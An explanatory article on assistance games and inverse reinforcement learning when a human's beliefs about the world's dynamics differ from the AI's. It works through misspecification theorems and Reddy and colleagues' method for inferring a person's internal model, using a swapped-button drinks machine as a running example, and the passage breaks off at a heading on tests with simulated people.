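# Assistance games and principal-agent models when the human and the AI have different models of the world

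## Assistance games and the assumption of a shared world

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that helps a person whose goal it does not know at the start. Researchers call the players the human and the robot, though the robot need not have a body. Both act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and its first common name, CIRL. The model is appealing because the robot has no goal of its own. It scores well only when the human gets what she wants, so watching, asking and holding back can all improve its score while it is unsure of her goal.

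The standard model also makes a less noticed assumption, that the human and the robot plan with the same, correct account of what actions do. People are often wrong about what their actions will do. They misremember which switch works which light, or expect a software setting to do something it doesn't do. A robot designed on the assumption that a person understands the machine she is using may misjudge what she wants from it.

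### Choices, rewards and dynamics

Assistance games build on the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of possible situations, called states, and a set of actions. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) represents what the decision-maker wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now.

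A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly with some randomness, and its value is the discounted sum of rewards that it brings on average. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that covers both economics and machine learning, start from the equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957. It ties the best value obtainable from one state to the values of the states that may follow:

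V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It depends on both what the person wants (r) and what she expects her actions to lead to (T), so an observer who sees only her choices sees only their combined effect.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from recorded behavior. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

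Any such inference needs an assumption about how behavior follows from reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls this the "model of behavior", and points out that even perfect knowledge of someone's policy leaves more than one reward function standing. Early work on IRL assumed that people act optimally. A softer assumption, now very common, is that they are Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

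π_H(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, she picks the better one 50 percent of the time at β = 0, 73 percent at β = 1, and 95 percent at β = 3. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person always takes the action that is best for her, and that her choices look random only because the observer cannot see some of the passing preferences that affect them. In both versions the exponent contains Q, which depends on T, so the formula can account for lapses in choosing but not for a wrong idea of what the actions do.

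### The game, element by element

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot learn a person's reward function by IRL and then adopt it. A robot that learned from watching people get coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself, when it should help them get it. IRL also assumes the person is an expert who acts as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't allow for her teaching the robot. The researchers instead proposed a cooperative game in which the human is also a player. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato), and the robot does not know which.

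| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | The ingredients prepared so far |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or nothing |
| T | The dynamics: the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Each prepared unit joins the rest |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters; only the human sees the actual one, θ | Sandwich or soup |
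| R | The reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for making the meal she wants, 0 otherwise |
| P_0 | The probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know | An empty counter, and the odds on each meal |
| γ | The discount factor | How much a delay costs |

At the start of the game, the initial state and θ are drawn from P_0. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, but the robot's policy takes in only the history of states and actions, not the rewards, so the robot can learn about θ only from what the human does.

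That gives the human a reason to choose actions for what they reveal. In an example from the 2016 paper, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples would be worth 1.02, and one of each only 1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of both, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 at first and gains her 4.1 afterward. Her signal depends on both players knowing what each choice produces.

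Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with the principal-agent models of economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, designs incentives for an agent, such as an employee, who has his own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI comes "entirely from the information asymmetry", because a designer who could write down the right reward function could program it in. This asymmetry concerns only the reward, and neither player in their game knows more than the other about how the world works.

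### Reduction to a single decision-maker

When cooperating players hold separate information, the general algorithms for solving their game take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator does not know θ, but because it knows the rule, the human's action gives it evidence about θ.

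This leaves one decision-maker facing a world with a hidden part, a problem known as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible goals. The coordinator has to track only the current state and the robot's belief, which is a probability for each θ. The 2016 paper proves that some optimal pair of policies depends only on these two things.

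The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator must choose among all possible decision rules for the human. With four actions for each player and two recipes, there are 16 rules and 64 combinations of a rule and a robot action. With ten recipes, there are more than four million combinations. Malik and colleagues reduce the coordinator's choices to the robot's four actions. Since the human knows both the state and θ, a planner can work out her best reply to any robot plan and discard every other rule. Their method also works for a Boltzmann-rational human, whereas the original reduction gave the robot an optimal policy only for a perfectly rational one.

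All of this works because θ is the human's only private information. If she also had a private model of the world, that would be private information too, but she would not know it was private, because she would take the model to be true.

### One transition function, three jobs

The equations in Malik and colleagues' paper show how much the model asks of T. Slightly simplified, the value to the human of an action, given her goal and the robot's plan, is

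Q_H(s, a_H; θ) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V(s′; θ)

where V is the value of carrying on from the next state. Put through the Boltzmann formula, Q_H yields the probability π_H of each thing she might do. Here T generates the human's behavior.

The robot then sees her action and revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

The robot assigns more probability to a goal if that goal would have made the human's action likely. It judges that likelihood using π_H, which was computed from T in the previous step, so its interpretation of her behavior also depends on T. Finally, the robot compares its own plans by summing over the states each could lead to, again using the probabilities in T.

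If the players may disagree about the world, these jobs call for different functions. Write T_H for the human's internal model, meaning the dynamics she believes in and plans by, and T_R for the robot's model. Her behavior comes from T_H. To interpret it, the robot needs an estimate of T_H, however wrong T_H may be. To predict the effects of its own actions it needs T_R, along with T_H again for guessing what she will do next. The standard game sets both equal to the true dynamics, and a single symbol can then stand in all three places. (Nothing guarantees that T_R is true, either. That it is true is a further assumption, convenient in examples.)

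Economists use the term rational expectations for the human half of this assumption, which is that people's subjective probabilities match the real ones. Rawat and Rust describe it as "a strong identifying assumption". It is useful because nobody can observe beliefs directly, but an analyst with enough records can estimate how often each state followed each action and use those frequencies in place of people's beliefs, which leaves the reward as the main unknown.

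### What the players can disagree about

With wrong dynamics, the human and the robot recognize the same states and agree on which one they are in, but differ over what an action will do. A human can also go wrong because she sees less than the robot does. For example, she may understand a coffee machine perfectly but be unable to see that its water tank is empty. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that earlier analyses let both players see the whole state, and studies games in which they do not. Many models still assume full visibility. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), where a robot helps people who switch goals partway through a task, both players can observe the full state at all times. An optimal human player in a partially observable game may not know the full state, but she still reasons from the right rules and the right prior. A human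 who has never heard of water tanks has a different problem, because her set of states doesn't include a full or an empty tank and so she cannot consider which it is.

In the simplest case where the human is wrong about the dynamics, a machine has two buttons. The left button gives tea and the right gives coffee, but the human believes the reverse. She wants coffee, so she presses left while a robot that knows the wiring watches.

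| Button | What it gives (T_R) | What the human expects (T_H) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Tea | Coffee |
| Right | Coffee | Tea |

Here T_R(tea | left) = 1 and T_H(coffee | left) = 1. Θ contains two goals, tea and coffee, and the reward is 1 if the drink she wants comes out and 0 otherwise. The state is fully visible, and both players would list the same possible states: no drink yet, tea, and coffee. She wants coffee, so under T_H pressing left is worth 1 to her and pressing right is worth 0. She therefore presses left 95 percent of the time at β = 3, and more often at higher β. Pressing left is sensible given her beliefs, but it will get her tea.

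### What recent work achieves, and what it keeps

For most of a decade, researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of Minecraft, a video game of placing and breaking blocks. The assistant helps a player build a house whose plan only the player can see, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct placement or removal scores 1, and each incorrect one scores −1. They first fix a model of the human, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. They then train a neural network to predict both the house and the player's next action, and a tree search uses those predictions to try out sequences of moves.

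With a simulated player, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the player's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158. Sixteen people then built houses with several kinds of help. They rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

Beliefs about the world could enter this system through the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models and found that those based only on reward predicted real players badly. One that approximates Boltzmann rationality had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of about 12, against about 2 for the best model that imitates recorded play. They chose a model that combines imitation and planning. Because this model copies what players do, it can pick up habits that stem from their misconceptions, but it has no separate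 T_H, so it doesn't represent what a player expected a move to accomplish. The omission matters little in this setting because both players see the same grid and each other's moves, a placed block stays where it is, and participants had a practice round to learn the controls.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how well a human and an assistant can learn to cooperate if they start with no agreed meaning for the human's actions. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight. Their algorithms, the first efficient ones with a guarantee for repeated assistance games, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of that pair's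 reward, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play continues. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists think are distinct turn out to be the same.

These guarantees depend on a very simple setting. No state carries over from one round to the next, so there are no dynamics for the human or the AI to be wrong about, and after each round the human learns what her other options would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work long interactions under a single preference and assistants with private information.

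Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, return to the human who acts to inform. In their example, two players assemble a shape from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A and places a block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot assumes that someone who wanted A would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted B would do it half the time. If it gave A probability b before her move, it now gives A probability 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, this is below one half, and the robot finishes shape B. It would also finish B if she put her block on top, so no first move of hers can stop it, however rational it takes her to be.

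Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human predicted how an ordinary IRL robot would respond and chose accordingly. A person who wanted B would do better to signal it with a block on top, so a block at the side means A, and in the limit of full rationality the robot becomes certain of A after one move. They prove that this single round of reasoning is optimal whenever each goal has a distinguishing action that the human can take without loss. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of actions on each side.

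The method still assumes one transition function and a prior that both players know, and it depends on them more than plain IRL does. The human chooses her signal by predicting what the robot will infer, and the robot reconstructs that prediction to interpret the signal, so a mistaken belief about what an action does would affect the calculation at each level. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot responds better to human cues even when its model of the human is inaccurate, but the inaccuracy they discuss is a human who does not mean to teach, rather than one who is wrong about the blocks.

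## The view that the human's mistakes can be treated as noise

The simplest response to model mismatch is to give the robot one transition function, assume that the human plans with it too, and let the rationality coefficient β account for her mistakes. If she makes mistakes often, the robot treats her as less reliable but keeps learning from her.

### The case for the standard model

One argument for treating the human's mistakes as noise is that the robot then has much less to learn. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function with a value for each action in each state has 400 numbers. A transition function has 39,600, because each of the 400 state-action pairs needs 99 probabilities for the next state (the hundredth follows from the rest). A robot that estimates the human's internal model as well as her goal must learn about a hundred times as many numbers from the same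 behavior, and it may estimate both poorly.

The robot also doesn't need to know exactly how error-prone the human is. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, given enough data, a learner with the wrong β still infers a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the real one. This is because β multiplies Q in the Boltzmann formula, so doubling β changes behavior in the same way as doubling every reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same fact to a closely related model of behavior, where the loss grows with the square of the error in the assumed randomness, so a small error causes very little loss.

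The Boltzmann model can also be used to learn from people who are not Boltzmann-rational, if the robot needs only to find the best policy and not to rank the others. Skalse and Abate showed that the human may then choose among inferior actions in any pattern, as long as she takes the best action in each state more often than any other. Her mistakes can include slips, lapses of attention and odd habits. A learner that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate such mistakes.

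No model of human behavior will ever be exact. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that if a mostly accurate model of behavior yields a mostly accurate reward function, designers can use imperfect models and keep improving them. But if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward function, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives theoretical and experimental reasons to expect that small errors in the model usually lead to only small errors in the reward function.

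### The two buttons again

The drinks machine shows what can go wrong. Its left button gives tea and its right gives coffee, but the human, who wants coffee, believes the reverse. In this example, β is 2 and the robot initially assigns equal probability to her wanting tea and wanting coffee.

The robot interprets her behavior using the real wiring. By its reckoning, someone who wanted tea would press left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and someone who wanted coffee would do so with probability 0.12. She presses left, and Bayes' rule gives

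P(tea | left) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

Each further press of the left button multiplies the odds on tea by e², about 7.4. The probability of tea rises to 0.98 after two presses and 0.998 after three. She presses right by accident only 12 percent of the time, and each of those presses divides the odds by the same amount. After ten presses, nine of them left, the robot puts the odds on tea at nearly nine million to one.

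A human who understands the machine and wants coffee may still sometimes slip. If her first press is a slip to the left, it misleads the robot just as badly, and the robot gives tea a probability of 0.88. But her slips are independent of one another, and each press is more likely to point toward her goal than away from it, so later presses will probably correct the robot's estimate. A false belief biases every press in the same direction, so averaging over more presses removes the randomness in the human's behavior but not the error caused by the belief.

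Assuming a less reliable human doesn't help much. If β is 0.5 in the robot's model, one press of left gives tea a probability of only 0.62, but the same ten presses raise it to 0.98. Lowering β slows the robot's move toward the wrong answer but doesn't stop it unless β is 0, and at that value the robot can't learn from any human's choices.

If the robot now fetches whichever drink it thinks she wants, she gets coffee 12 percent of the time after one press and about 4 percent after three, compared with 50 percent if it ignored her and tossed a coin.

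The robot could not detect its mistake from the record of presses. A tea drinker who knew the wiring would also press left 88 percent of the time, so the wrong explanation fits the human's behavior perfectly. The tolerance that Skalse and Abate proved does not help here either, because the action she takes most often is the worst one for her. A robot that allowed for a mistaken human would have the right explanation among its hypotheses, but it might not be able to identify it.

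The example assumes that she never learns. A real person would see tea come out and try the other button. The mistaken beliefs that do lasting harm are those whose consequences are delayed, unseen, or seem to be someone else's fault.

### Why a small error can be enough

Mixing up the buttons on a drinks machine is an extreme error, so a defender of the standard model could fairly reply that most false beliefs are milder. Skalse and Abate's work on misspecified dynamics is directly relevant to this reply. Its central idea is an operation they call S′-redistribution.

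In their papers, the reward may depend on both an action and the state that follows it. S′-redistribution means moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the machine has a third button, which dispenses one of two snacks at random, and no other button offers either of them. The human believes that the two snacks are equally likely. The button is then worth 0 to her on average whether she doesn't care about snacks or values one at 100 and the other at −100. She will treat it the same way in both cases, so no number of observations can show which is true of her.

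If the real chance of the first snack is 51 percent, the button is still worth 0 to the indifferent person, but it is worth 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2 to the other person. If she values the snacks at 100,000 and −100,000, the button is worth 2,000 to her, and if the signs are reversed, it is worth −2,000. Her belief is off by one percentage point in every case, but the difference between the button's real values under the two reward functions can be arbitrarily large. An error of one in a million could produce the same differences if the values of the snacks were large enough.

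Skalse and Abate concluded in 2023 that a learner using the wrong transition function is not guaranteed to infer a reward with even the same optimal policies as the real one. This holds for any model of behavior that S′-redistribution leaves unaffected, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behavior. They presumed at the time that a nearly correct transition function would give a nearly correct result, and left the matter for later work.

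Later work was less encouraging. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are nearly unrelated and lie about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed dynamics differ at all from those behind the behavior, even for a single action in a single state, the learned reward function cannot be guaranteed to lie closer than 0.5 to the real one. In the worst case, the learner can end up with a reward function unrelated to the real one.

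They also give a less artificial example, on a grid. Suppose the human thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right will take her straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. In fact the floor is dry and she would go straight. Consider two reward functions:

| Where a move takes her | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
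| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On a slippery floor, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both descriptions of her, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so she would behave the same way whichever was correct. On the dry floor, stepping right is worth 1 under the first description and −1 under the second, so a robot that settled on the wrong one would take her in the wrong direction.

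These theorems describe the worst case, so one troublesome pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if inference would work well for nearly all the others. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer might recover some protection by ruling out such pairs in advance. The designer would have to be sure she had not also ruled out the human's actual reward.

### Conditions under which small errors stay small

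Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. They measure the error in a human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behavior, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and real parameters. They then construct a hypothetical human whose reward the learner infers incorrectly.

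In the paper's example, an action is any number from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high actions bring more reward. The human's θ is close to 0, so she should favor low actions. She behaves just as the learner assumes, except that she greatly overrates a tiny interval of actions near 1. The learner sees her take one of these actions and concludes that θ is close to 1. Because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow, the learner's model of her behavior can be almost perfect while its estimate of her reward is almost as wrong as it could be. The construction works for any data set, as long as actions are continuous.

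Hong and colleagues don't think this matters much in practice, because the human's quirk has to occur at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. They identify two assumptions that rule it out. One is that a single setting of the reward parameters fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward everywhere, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, if raising a reward has started to make an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This condition can fail in ordinary settings. On one three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

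When both assumptions hold,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average runs over the states that the human actually visits. Hong and colleagues also work out what this means for false internal dynamics. Let Δ be the largest L1 distance between the human's transition probabilities and the assumed ones, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, for whichever action she misjudges most. The divergence is then at most

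2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward in absolute terms. Halving her error about the world at least halves this limit.

The limit can be very loose. In the grid that Hong and colleagues use for their experiments, which has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit is 75,000 times Δ, so practical reassurance has to come from the experiments.

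In the first simulation, a human crosses a grid toward a distant goal with a reward of 3, past lava with a reward of 0 and a nearer stopping place with a reward of 1. Her moves go astray 30 percent of the time, but she believes it happens less often, so she heads for the goal when stopping early would be better. A learner that assumes her beliefs are correct then misjudges how much she values the goal. The error in the inferred reward grew with the gap between modeled and actual behavior, but less than proportionally. Results were similar in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game, with simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines push.

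Hong and colleagues then collected play from ten people. They tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and gave the learner a series of human models ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation. The closer the model was to how people actually played, the smaller the error in the inferred reward, with no sign that a small modeling error could cause a large mistake.

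This result supports the view that imperfect models are worth improving. But in all these experiments the learner had to estimate only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, and was given the rest of the reward function.

### Which assumptions account for the difference

The two sets of results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples are pairs of reward functions that lead a person with the human's beliefs to behave identically. Hong and colleagues set such pairs aside because they regard ambiguity about the reward as a separate problem from sensitivity to a wrong human model. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit equally well. With false dynamics, the two problems are hard to separate because the ambiguity is what lets a tiny error in T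 do so much damage.

The researchers also mean different things by a small error in the reward. If one person values coffee at 0.01 more than tea and another values tea at 0.01 more than coffee, their rewards are close by Hong and colleagues' measure. By Skalse and Abate's, they are as far apart as possible, because the two people rank the drinks in opposite orders. Neither measure is right for every purpose. A robot that confuses these two people will bring the wrong drink, but the mistake will matter little to either of them.

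People infer rewards, instead of just copying behavior, so that a robot can act well in new surroundings. Hong and colleagues therefore compare the parameters of the inferred and real rewards, but their result is limited because some surroundings magnify tiny differences between the two. Without knowing where the robot will work, nobody can bound the harm that a small error in the parameters will do.

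Whether a designer can safely treat the human's mistakes as noise depends largely on how well she knows the form of the goal beforehand. In the example of the machine with two buttons and two possible goals, suppose the left button gives coffee nine times in ten and tea otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. The human thinks each button gives its usual drink only eight times in ten. She wants coffee and presses left. At β = 2, the robot assigns a probability of 0.83 to her wanting coffee, while an observer who knew her beliefs would assign 0.77. The robot is slightly overconfident but right about what she wants. Her small error is harmless because, with only two possible goals, the robot has no way to shift reward among outcomes. A household assistant that has to consider any goal a person might have is much more vulnerable to such errors.

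None of this helps the robot in the swapped-buttons case. That case can satisfy both of Hong and colleagues' assumptions, with the parameter standing for how much the person prefers coffee to tea. But the divergence between her assumed and real behavior is about 1.5, compared with 0.013 in the nine-in-ten case. Their theorem guarantees a small error in the reward only if the human model already predicts her behavior well for her real goal.

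### How much performance the robot could lose

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, take a more direct route and bound the loss in performance. Their learner assumes maximum causal entropy, a relative of Boltzmann rationality in which a person seeks reward while keeping her choices as random as she can. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, apply the bound to people who plan with a simplified picture of a task. It limits the gap in value between the policy that a learner would reach by allowing for the person's picture and the one it reaches by assuming that she plans with the true dynamics:

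performance gap ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × Δ

Here Δ is again the largest L1 distance between the two sets of transition probabilities.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.95/0.0025, or 380 times R_max. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the value of any policy lies between −20 and 20 times R_max, so two policies can differ by at most 40 times R_max. The bound reaches that maximum when Δ is 40/380, or about 0.105. This corresponds to misplacing 5.3 percentage points of probability, because the L1 distance counts a shift between outcomes twice, once where the probability leaves and once where it arrives. If, for even one action in one state, the human expects an outcome half the time and it happens 56 percent of the time, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

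The position gets worse as the robot looks further ahead:

| Discount factor γ | Multiplier of R_max × Δ | Largest possible gap, in units of R_max | Misplaced probability at which the bound becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 100 percent |
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 25 percent |
| 0.9 | 90 | 20 | 11 percent |
| 0.95 | 380 | 40 | 5.3 percent |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 200 | 1.0 percent |

The loss may be small even when the bound is empty, because Δ comes from the single action whose effects are misjudged most, and nobody may ever take that action. A typical task will go much better than the bound guarantees. But Viano and colleagues describe their bound as tight, so a better guarantee would need to use more than the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the largest error. They also propose a learning algorithm meant to withstand mismatched dynamics. It uses ideas from robust reinforcement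 learning, which trains policies to cope with a range of possible dynamics.

### Whether more data would help

Some of the loss in any real system comes from having too few observations, and a designer might hope that a large enough data set would remove the rest. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) examines a version of this question in which the learner doesn't watch a person act. Instead, it shows her two recorded sequences of behavior and asks which she prefers, as developers do when they train language models on human feedback. Her choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula for two options.

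Part of the world's state is hidden from the learner, which estimates it at each step using a slightly wrong model of the dynamics. The resulting errors carry over into its account of what each sequence contained, and so into its estimate of the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the final error by a sum of three terms. One comes from having a limited number of comparisons, N, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The other two come from the inexact dynamics and from a correction that keeps the estimate stable, and collecting more comparisons does not directly reduce either.

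They also estimate when extra comparisons stop being worthwhile. If ε is the average error in the learner's probabilities for the hidden state, the two remaining terms are on the order of √ε. The sampling term falls to that level after roughly 1/ε comparisons. For an ε of 0.01, that could be hundreds or thousands of comparisons, depending on problem-specific constants. After that, the wrong dynamics account for most of the bound.

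In this study the learner has the wrong dynamics, while the person judges each sequence by what really happened, so the results don't directly apply to a human with false beliefs. They do show that the robot's own errors about the world, in T_R, can set a similar limit, and that asking for preferences instead of watching actions does not remove it. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the learner can lower the limit by collecting more data on how the world behaves. When the human is the one who is mistaken, the corresponding data would be evidence of what she believes, and the standard model has no way to use it.

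## The view that the robot should infer the mistaken model and serve the goal behind it

A person who keeps pressing the wrong button may be choosing well given how she thinks the machine is wired. If the robot can work out what she believes about the wiring, her presses again become good evidence of what she wants. In the drinks example, a robot that knows she has mixed up the two buttons assigns a probability of 0.88 to her wanting coffee rather than tea after she presses the left button once. It can then press the right-hand button to get her coffee.

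Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a working method. To illustrate a common mistaken model, they cite a classic study of projectile motion, which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Researchers in neuroscience and education had already inferred people's internal models in narrower settings. Reddy and colleagues wanted a method that would work in large, continuous worlds, and a way to use the inferred models to help people.

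### Learning the internal model from tasks with known goals

The robot can infer the human's internal model, T_H, only from her choices, which also depend on what she wants. Reddy and colleagues therefore have the person first perform training tasks whose rewards the robot knows, such as reaching a marked square, so it can attribute systematic oddities in her behavior to her beliefs. The robot then uses the learned T_H on tasks whose goals it does not know. In principle, the method could also learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct model too hard to learn. They assume that T_H stays the same over time, that the robot knows the real dynamics, and that the person acts nearly optimally according to her own model.

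They call the method inverse soft Q-learning. The person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, so the size of the rewards now determines how reliably she picks the better action. For training task i, her values satisfy what researchers call the soft Bellman equation:

Q_i(s, a) = Σ_s′ T_H(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)], where V_i(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_i(s, a)

The equation is "soft" because V_i is a smoothed maximum over the values of all her actions, rather than the value of the best one. Each task has its own reward and therefore its own Q, but all the tasks share one T_H, since her idea of how the controls work does not change when the target moves.

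The learner adjusts the Q-values and T_H together. The Q-values must make her recorded actions likely. Left alone, they could do that without saying anything about the world, so the method ties them to T_H by requiring the soft Bellman equation to hold. Let δ_i(s, a) be the left side of that equation minus the right side. The learner then has to

minimize −Σ log π_i(a | s), subject to δ_i(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action

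where the sum runs over her recorded actions and π_i is the Boltzmann policy for Q_i. Because it is difficult to satisfy all these equations exactly, Reddy and colleagues use the penalty method, which replaces the constraint with a cost for breaking it:

cost = −Σ log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The number ρ sets how heavily an inconsistency is penalized. The learner can't check every state in a continuous world, so it checks a sample of states and actions from random play. It also uses a deterministic T_H, so it only has to consider one next state for each state and action instead of integrating over all possible next states.

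The drinks machine shows how choices can reveal a belief. Suppose the robot knows that the human wants coffee, that a coffee is worth 2 to her and that one press ends the task. Then Q(left) is 2 × T_H(coffee | left), and Q(right) is 2 × T_H(coffee | right). If she presses left 88 percent of the time, the Boltzmann formula implies that Q(left) exceeds Q(right) by 2. The gap can be that large only if she believes that left always produces coffee and right never does. If she pressed left 73 percent of the time, the gap would be 1, and many beliefs would fit. She might think that left always produces coffee and right does half the time, or that left does half the time and right never does.

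### Narrowing down the possible beliefs

This ambiguity is much worse in larger problems. With one training task, the learner can explain an action by assuming that the person expected it to take her straight to the target. Such a model fits her behavior on that task but provides no useful information about her beliefs.

One remedy is to record her on several tasks and require T_H to be the same in all of them. If she presses the same key in the same place while heading for different targets, this rules out a model in which that key always leads to the current target.

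The other remedy, the action-intent prior, assumes that she expects each action to do something that some action really does. It writes T_H as a mixture of real effects:

T_H(s′ | s, a) = Σ_a* T_R(s′ | s, a*) f(a* | s, a)

Here a is the action she takes, and a* is the one she would have taken had she known the real dynamics. The learner estimates f, the probability of each intended action given the actual one, and computes T_H from it. For the drinks machine, f(right | left) = 1, since she presses left to get what the right button gives. In a world with 49 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted T_H has 9,408 free parameters, while f has only 588. However, the robot can no longer represent some mistakes, such as a person's belief that the left button dispenses soup when no button does.

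### Carrying the intention over to the real world

Once the robot has an estimate of T_H, it can help without knowing the person's reward function. It takes her input, a_H, works out which next state she expects, and substitutes the real action that comes closest to producing it. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. The robot executes

a_R = argmin over a of D_KL( T_H(s′ | s, a_H) ‖ T_R(s′ | s, a) )

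where D_KL is the KL divergence between the outcome she expects and the outcome each available action would really bring. When she presses left on the drinks machine, she expects coffee with certainty. The right button really gives coffee with certainty, so its divergence is zero and the robot presses it. The robot never has to ask whether she likes coffee.

This is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine jointly control a system. Earlier methods needed either a description of the task or feedback from the user. Here the person still chooses every step, and the robot changes only how the controls respond.

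### Tests with simulated people

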